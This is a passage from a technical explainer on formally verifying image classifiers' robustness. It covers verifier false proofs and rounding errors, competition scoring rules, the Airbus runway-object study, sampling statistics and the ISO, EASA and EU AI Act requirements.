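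Zhou and colleagues then ran PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts, followed by AutoAttack, and kept only the planted counterexamples that both attacks missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They also included instances without a planted counterexample, so developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

The benchmark exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two tools computed bounds with the same library, which had a bug in how it handled average pooling, an operation that slides a window over the picture and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. On two such networks with ten planted counterexamples in all, both tools reported ten proofs when they split on hidden units. The library's developers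 have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the tool's connection to an external solver.

If two verifiers share a library, their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is right. SuperSimple, the basic tool in the 2026 contest, uses the same library.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

Ladner and colleagues list how often each tool gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no such cases, α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955.

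These counts don't measure how many false proofs each tool gave, because the published totals don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool returned, and it received no credit for any of them. Of NeuralSAT's 94 cases, 86 came from the sentence classifiers and eight from SoundnessBench, as did α,β-CROWN's one case.

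The counts also leave out any false proof for which no tool found a counterexample. The tool Act received full credit for proving all 200 instances of the transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN left dozens of them unresolved. Act's proofs may be correct, but independent confirmation would be useful. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported proofs of every transformer instance, and that result turned out to be unsound.

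SoundnessBench helps to detect verifiers that claim false proofs. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the 2025 contest's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. A tool could have avoided all penalties on that benchmark by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version also includes properties that hold, and five tools each received credit for 14 proofs.

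Ladner and colleagues also changed the rule for counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs outside the stated limits if they were within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. The two-input example with c = 2.01 is robust on the square, but with a tolerance of 0.01, a tool could return x1 = 1.006 and x2 = 0, where the margin is −0.002. That point is outside the square, so it does not disprove robustness on the square.

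A counterexample's input must now satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof. With c = 2.00005, for instance, a tool would earn full points for either reporting a proof or submitting (1, 0) as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in such borderline cases the result still depends on the software that runs the network.

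### Remedies and what they cost

A verifier can reproduce the deployed program's arithmetic exactly. Szász and colleagues proved that interval propagation is practically sound if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. The engineer then has to know every detail of the deployment and keep it unchanged, and a new library version could invalidate the proof. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers by size isn't enough to find it, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since its rounding errors have a known limit.

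Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding to the certificate. The condition margin > K·ε becomes, in simplified form,

margin > K·ε + D

where D limits how much rounding can change the margin anywhere in the ball. A larger Lipschitz constant can't replace D, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. In the two-input network with the added constant B, the rounding error at (1, 0) is 2, so D must be at least 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5 and K·ε is 2, so the image no longer gets a certificate.

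The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It still takes only milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and its allowance for floating-point execution eliminates few certificates on any of his networks except the CIFAR-10 classifier. Measuring a 64-bit version of that network before deployment recovers most of the certificates lost there. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution, loses most of its certificates on most of Murray's 32-bit networks. Murray's method works only on fully connected networks with ReLU or similarly simple units, and its Lipschitz bounds are looser than those of a complete verifier.

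One can rule out bugs in the certifier's code by verifying the certifier itself. Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against a formal specification. This excludes all three flaws they had found in the earlier certifier. They chose a simple method based on Lipschitz constants because, by an estimate they cite, verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it. Arithmetic with exact fractions is also slow, and Murray reports that using it to compute the constants is impractical for larger networks.

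Even this certifier, for which Murray found false certificates, assumes exact arithmetic in the network. He checked the theory behind his own method in Rocq, a proof checker, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

For large verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, it may be more practical to check each result than to check the whole program. Some verifiers can write out a proof that a much smaller program checks. For the two-input example with c = 2.5, the proof would list the three cases from branch and bound with a lower bound for each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the square and that each bound is correct, without searching for the right splits. A proof with a million splits would need far more storage and take far longer to check.

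Zhou and colleagues note that existing tools of this kind work only with particular verifiers. The contest doesn't yet require checkable proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. A checker that assumes exact arithmetic would also accept a proof whose conclusion is false for the deployed program because of rounding.

### Running the deployed program on neighbours

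The neighbourhood in a proof is usually defined on the numbers that enter the network, but noise or an attacker may change the picture before that point. Engineers can test what the proof assumes by running the complete program, from the camera file to the final class.

**Resizing.** If the program shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of pixels, changing each camera pixel by at most 8/255 changes each average by at most 8/255, so a proof at that radius still applies. Bicubic resizing, a common alternative, gives some pixels negative weights. In one standard version, the absolute values of the weights can add up to 1.56, so a change of 8/255 in the photograph can become 12.5/255 at the network's input, which is outside the range the proof covers.

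JPEG compression rounds the average brightness of each block of 64 pixels. If the rounding step corresponds to two brightness levels, raising a single pixel by one level can push the average past a rounding threshold and make the whole decoded block two levels brighter. A proof that covers changes of up to one level (1/255) per pixel in the decoded picture doesn't cover this change.

**Quantisation.** Engineers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. In the two-input example with c = 2.01, rounding c to the nearest multiple of 0.035 changes it to 1.995. The smallest margin then falls from 0.01 to −0.005, even if every other weight stays exact. A proof for the original network therefore does not guarantee anything about the quantised one, so the engineer should verify the quantised version if the tool supports it.

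A practical test has four steps:

1. Run the deployed program and the verified network on the same images and neighbours, and record the largest difference between their margins.
2. Compare that difference with the smallest margin the verifier has proven. If the two are similar in size, the proof is not reliable for this program.
3. Repeat the comparison with every batch size, processor and library version that the system will use.
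4. Run an attack on the deployed program, and include the points where the verifier's lower bound was smallest.

Differences outside the sample may be larger than any found in it, so passing this test doesn't make the proof hold for the running system. But Szász and colleagues point out that a search that runs the deployed implementation never rejects a robust program.

Testing the running network can take very little computation. All eight verifiers missed the backdoor triggered by precision, but running the network on a few dozen labelled digits at the triggering precision would have shown that it got nearly all of them wrong.

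## From results on single images to a claim about a deployed system

Even when a proof holds for the running program, it covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image, and the deployed system will mostly receive other images. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods, lists this as a drawback of local robustness and contrasts local properties with global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. Engineers can state a global property for an aircraft collision-avoidance network because each input has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed, and a range of valid values. A single pixel has no such meaning, so for photographs they have to treat the tested images as a sample of those the system will receive.

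### What a sample of images can show

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 test images at random from the kind the system will meet, and a verifier certifies 600 of them. The certified share is 60%, with a sampling error at 95% confidence of

1.96·√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000) ≈ 3 percentage points

The verifier would therefore probably certify between 57% and 63% of all images of this kind. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would require running the verifier on about 9,200 images.

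The 600 proofs remove the uncertainty inside 600 neighbourhoods, but not the three points of uncertainty that come from the choice of images. In the two-input example with c = 2.5, a verifier can prove robustness on the whole square around (0, 0). If the next image is at (3, 0) and belongs to the same class, its margin is −3.5. The proof does not rule this out, because (3, 0) is outside the square.

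Undecided images widen the range. Suppose that of the other 400 images, the network misclassifies 100, attacks find counterexamples for 200, and 100 remain undecided. True robust accuracy on the sample is then between 60% and 70%. Sampling error at both ends extends this range to about 57% to 73% for future images.

These figures hold only if future images come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose the verifier certifies 70% of daylight images and 20% of night images, and the sample is four-fifths daylight. The overall share certified is 60%, but it would be 45% for a system that takes half its images at night.

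The images also have to be independent. If the 1,000 images come from 50 recordings with 20 nearly identical frames each, the sampling error is about 14 points instead of three. The error is also larger for small classes. If the sample has only 40 pictures of people, a certified share of 60% for that class is uncertain by 15 points. Even if the verifier certified all 1,000 independent images, up to 0.3% of future images could still lack a proof, according to the 3/n rule for random draws.

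Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a formal method for bounding errors on unseen data, where engineers usually rely on statistics. Any such bound needs an assumption connecting tested inputs to untested ones, because a network's weights don't determine the right answer for a new photograph.

### A runway-object classifier at Airbus

Airbus has tested classifiers that recognise objects near a taxiing aircraft, with the aim of reducing pilots' workload. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on one prototype in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024). Their images came from a project that had recorded video on 400 flights. They cropped these to greyscale pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each centred on one object, and then reduced them to 32 by 32.

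The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not intend to use this version in its products.

Elboher and colleagues checked three kinds of change around each correctly classified image:

- noise: each pixel value may change independently by up to ε
- brightness: x′ = x + b, with b between −β and β
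- contrast: x′ = μ + k·(x − μ), with k between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, and μ fixed at 0.2585

For brightness, they added an input layer like the one described earlier for haze. The pixels can vary at the same time, so the verifier can check noise and brightness together. Contrast multiplies the pixel values by k, and the product is linear only if either k or the pixel values are fixed. They therefore built a separate network for each image and did not combine contrast with noise.

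Verifying an image at every combination of five noise limits and six brightness limits would take up to 30 verifier runs. Most of these runs are unnecessary because the neighbourhoods are nested. A counterexample found at one pair of limits is still a counterexample if either limit is raised, and a proof still holds if either limit is lowered.

The two-input example with c = 1.99 shows how the search saves verifier runs. With noise up to ε and brightness changes up to β around (0, 0), the smallest margin is 1.99 − 2(ε + β). The search starts at the strongest noise and the weakest brightness change. It lowers the noise limit after a counterexample and raises the brightness limit after a proof. The numbered cells show the order of the verifier runs, and the search deduces the results for the other cells.

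| Noise limit | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.8 | fails (1) | fails | fails | fails |
| ε = 0.6 | proven (2) | fails (3) | fails | fails |
| ε = 0.4 | proven | proven (4) | fails (5) | fails |
| ε = 0.2 | proven | proven | proven (6) | fails (7) |

Seven runs are enough to determine the results for all 16 combinations. On the runway classifier, Elboher and colleagues needed 13,231 runs for noise and brightness and deduced the other 59% of the results. For changes in contrast, they used repeated halving, which took 3,915 runs and let them deduce the other 62%. Timeouts make the method less effective, because an "unknown" result at one limit can't be used to deduce the results at others. They allowed more than six hours per run and 80 hours per image, but the noise and brightness analysis still timed out on 48 images.

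The following counts come from their appendix. The noise and brightness rows cover the 1,097 images whose runs finished, and the contrast rows cover all 1,145. The last column is the remainder.

| Change | Limit | Proven | Counterexample | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
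| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness. That conclusion would hold even if all 537 undecided images were robust, because 30% of the images would still fail at a noise limit of 0.05, compared with 13% at a brightness limit ten times as large.

The comparison between noise and brightness is uneven, though, because noise can change 1,024 pixel values independently, while a brightness change is set by a single number. The noise neighbourhood at 0.05 therefore contains every brightness change up to 0.05. The 0.05 limit is about 13/255, well above the 8/255 common in attack tests. Elboher and colleagues relate the result to noise from camera sensors, but a sensor would almost never produce the worst combination of pixel changes, which is what a verifier looks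 for.

They find it reassuring that changes in brightness and contrast do less harm, since outdoor light is hard to predict. That conclusion is reasonable for changes that affect the whole image equally, but not for glare or a shadow across half a vehicle.

The network classified 958 of the 1,342 test images (71%) correctly with a proof at the largest brightness limit. The sampling error is 2.4 percentage points if the images are independent, but frames from the same flight may resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The test images were also already centred on an object. In an aircraft, another component would have to find the object and crop the image, and the proofs don't cover that component's mistakes.

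### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, cover the subject in the 24029 series. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. Part 2, the 2023 standard on formal methods, accepts statistical analysis as a way to demonstrate robustness but reserves the word "proving" for formal analysis. Under Part 2, anyone who claims that a network is stable has to specify the sets of inputs and outputs. A comparison between two networks counts as accurate only if both perform the same task and the criterion covers the same inputs and proves the same objective.

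Part 3 covers statistical methods and was still a draft in the latest versions. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated it for comment in December 2025, and Germany's standards body listed ISO/IEC (2026) as a draft in February 2026. It accepts testing, including attacks, and states plainly that sampling methods for estimating failure probabilities are "not sound". Its main demands are that engineers:

- choose and justify the pass mark before the assessment
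- use data that represent the conditions of use
- test realistic combinations of changes as well as single ones
- keep collecting data in operation and test again

The draft lets each organisation set its own pass mark, so two companies could follow it and accept very different failure rates. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists standardised certification procedures and accepted benchmarks among the things the field still needs.

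The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been preparing in stages for machine learning. Issue 02 of its concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In it, EASA sets out objectives for applicants but warns that they are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Elboher and colleagues report that EASA expects neural network verification to become a likely means of compliance but considers today's tools limited in scale.

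EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, describes a joint study with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. The partners applied formal methods, supported by statistics, to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They found that formal methods could help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the tools needed further development to scale. The network guides maintenance on the ground and doesn't process photographs, so the study is only indirect evidence about image classifiers. Collins Aerospace (2023) presents formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for some key objectives, which would make proof an accepted way to comply rather than a requirement.

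EASA planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in May 2022. EASA lists vision-based maintenance inspection as one of MLEAP's three use cases. In its final report, EASA treats representative data, generalisation and robustness as separate subjects. A verifier can provide direct evidence about robustness, but it can't show that the test images represent the airports where an aircraft will operate.

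Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, including, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. The article prescribes no radius, pass mark or formal proof, so a provider may rely on testing if it can justify the level achieved. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

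The Act applies Article 15 to aircraft equipment only indirectly, by requiring future aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account. In response, EASA has proposed detailed specifications, which are not binding. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to individual fields of aviation.

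### An order of work with stopping rules

An engineer can save most of the computing time by running the fast methods first and stopping as soon as a result answers the question. The 1,000 images from the earlier example can be used again.

1. Define the property. Write down where the images come from, the neighbourhood, the required output and the pass mark. Stop if people can't agree on the right answer for the most strongly altered neighbours, because every later result would be ambiguous.
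2. Run cheap tests: the unaltered images, a corruption suite and some random neighbours. If the network already misses the pass mark, repair it before going further.
3. Attack the images that passed, and check that the attack works. Each valid counterexample settles its image. In the example, attacks leave 700 of the 1,000 images, so true robust accuracy in the sample can't exceed 70%. If the pass mark is 75%, no proof can rescue the network, and the verifier never needs to run.
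4. Enumerate any neighbourhood with few distinct images, such as whole-number brightness changes. If none fail, this is already a proof. If combining changes produces too many settings, leave them to the verifier.
5. Verify what remains, starting with quick bounds and using nested neighbourhoods to avoid unnecessary runs. With a pass mark of 55%, the engineer can stop at 600 proofs, because 57% is still above it after sampling error. With a pass mark of 65%, the 100 undecided images matter, and a longer time limit may settle them. When the time budget runs out, report proofs, counterexamples and undecided images separately.
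6. Run the deployed build and the verified network on the same images, the known counterexamples and the neighbours with the smallest margins. Hold the release if the differences approach the smallest proven margin.

Before the first step, the engineer should set aside a second sample of images, to be used only for the final assessment. Repairing the network after a failed test and then retesting it on the same images makes the final percentage too optimistic.

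The draft of Part 3 requires engineers to consider changes in arithmetic and reordered calculations when they reassess a network for new hardware or software. NASA (2024) likewise collects the evidence needed for machine-learnt components integrated into aircraft systems, rather than for the network alone. After release, engineers should compare new camera images with the original sample. If they start using a runway camera at night, they need a new sample, even if the network hasn't changed.

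### The methods side by side

The costs in this table are per image and come from the examples in earlier sections or from the runway study.

| Method | What a good result supports | Main assumption | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | With stated confidence, at most a given share of neighbours fail | Independent draws from a stated distribution | About 1,000 runs for a limit of 0.3% | Misses rare failures |
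| Corruption suite | The network has this accuracy on these alterations | The alterations resemble those in use | 75 runs for ImageNet-C | Omits other alterations and strengths |
| Attack | This search found no counterexample | Useful gradients and suitable settings | 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 runs for AutoAttack | Gets stuck where gradients mislead it |
| Enumeration | No neighbour fails | The list is complete | 200 runs for brightness, 250,000 for slanting | Becomes too large when changes combine |
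| Grid with a Lipschitz constant | No neighbour fails, even between grid points | A proven limit on how fast the margin changes | Multiplies with each added parameter | A loose limit gives no proof, and a guessed one may give a false proof |
| Incomplete verifier | No neighbour fails | Sound software and matching arithmetic | About two runs for interval propagation, more for tighter bounds | Returns "unknown" for robust images |
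| Complete verifier | No neighbour fails, or a counterexample exists | The same | Seconds to many hours | Runs out of time |
| Randomized smoothing | With stated confidence, the vote stays the same within a radius | The system uses the voting classifier | About 100,000 runs to certify, and many at each use | Doesn't protect the base network |
| Test of the deployed build | The program gave acceptable answers on the inputs tried | The tested set-up matches the one in use | One run per input | Misses differences on other inputs |

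### Are proofs of small neighbourhoods worth their cost?

The main objection to such proofs is that important failures may occur on inputs they don't cover. A taxiing aircraft encounters rain, dusk and vehicles that its designers never photographed, and a proof about small changes to a known image doesn't apply to these conditions. The proofs may also reveal little that a good attack would miss. On four image benchmarks in the 2026 contest, a basic PGD attack found nearly all the known counterexamples. Training a network so that its robustness can be proved often lowers its accuracy. Image size is also a limitation, as the Airbus images were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels before verification.

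However, a correct proof still holds when someone finds a better attack, as long as the network and arithmetic stay the same. Robustness figures based on attacks can fall, as they did when Croce and Hein's AutoAttack lowered nearly all the published figures they checked. Verifiers settled most of the cases that PGD left open on the contest's image classifiers, which is the only reason researchers know how rarely PGD fails on them. Elboher and colleagues also report that analyses like theirs are helping Airbus to develop more robust models.

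If nobody is trying to fool the camera, proofs about brightness and contrast seem worthwhile, because those changes do occur and the contrast runs on the runway classifier took less than five minutes on average at every limit. Proofs about arbitrary pixel noise are harder to justify for such a camera. Some of the effort they take would be better spent collecting pictures at night and in rain, because sampling error and unrepresentative images remain even if every neighbourhood is proven.

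A guarantee for every neighbour is more valuable when an outsider can alter the input, as with a program that screens uploaded pictures, provided the network is small enough to verify. The guarantee helps only against an attacker who stays inside the neighbourhood. It does not cover someone who pastes a large sticker over part of the picture, because the sticker can change pixel values by more than 8/255.
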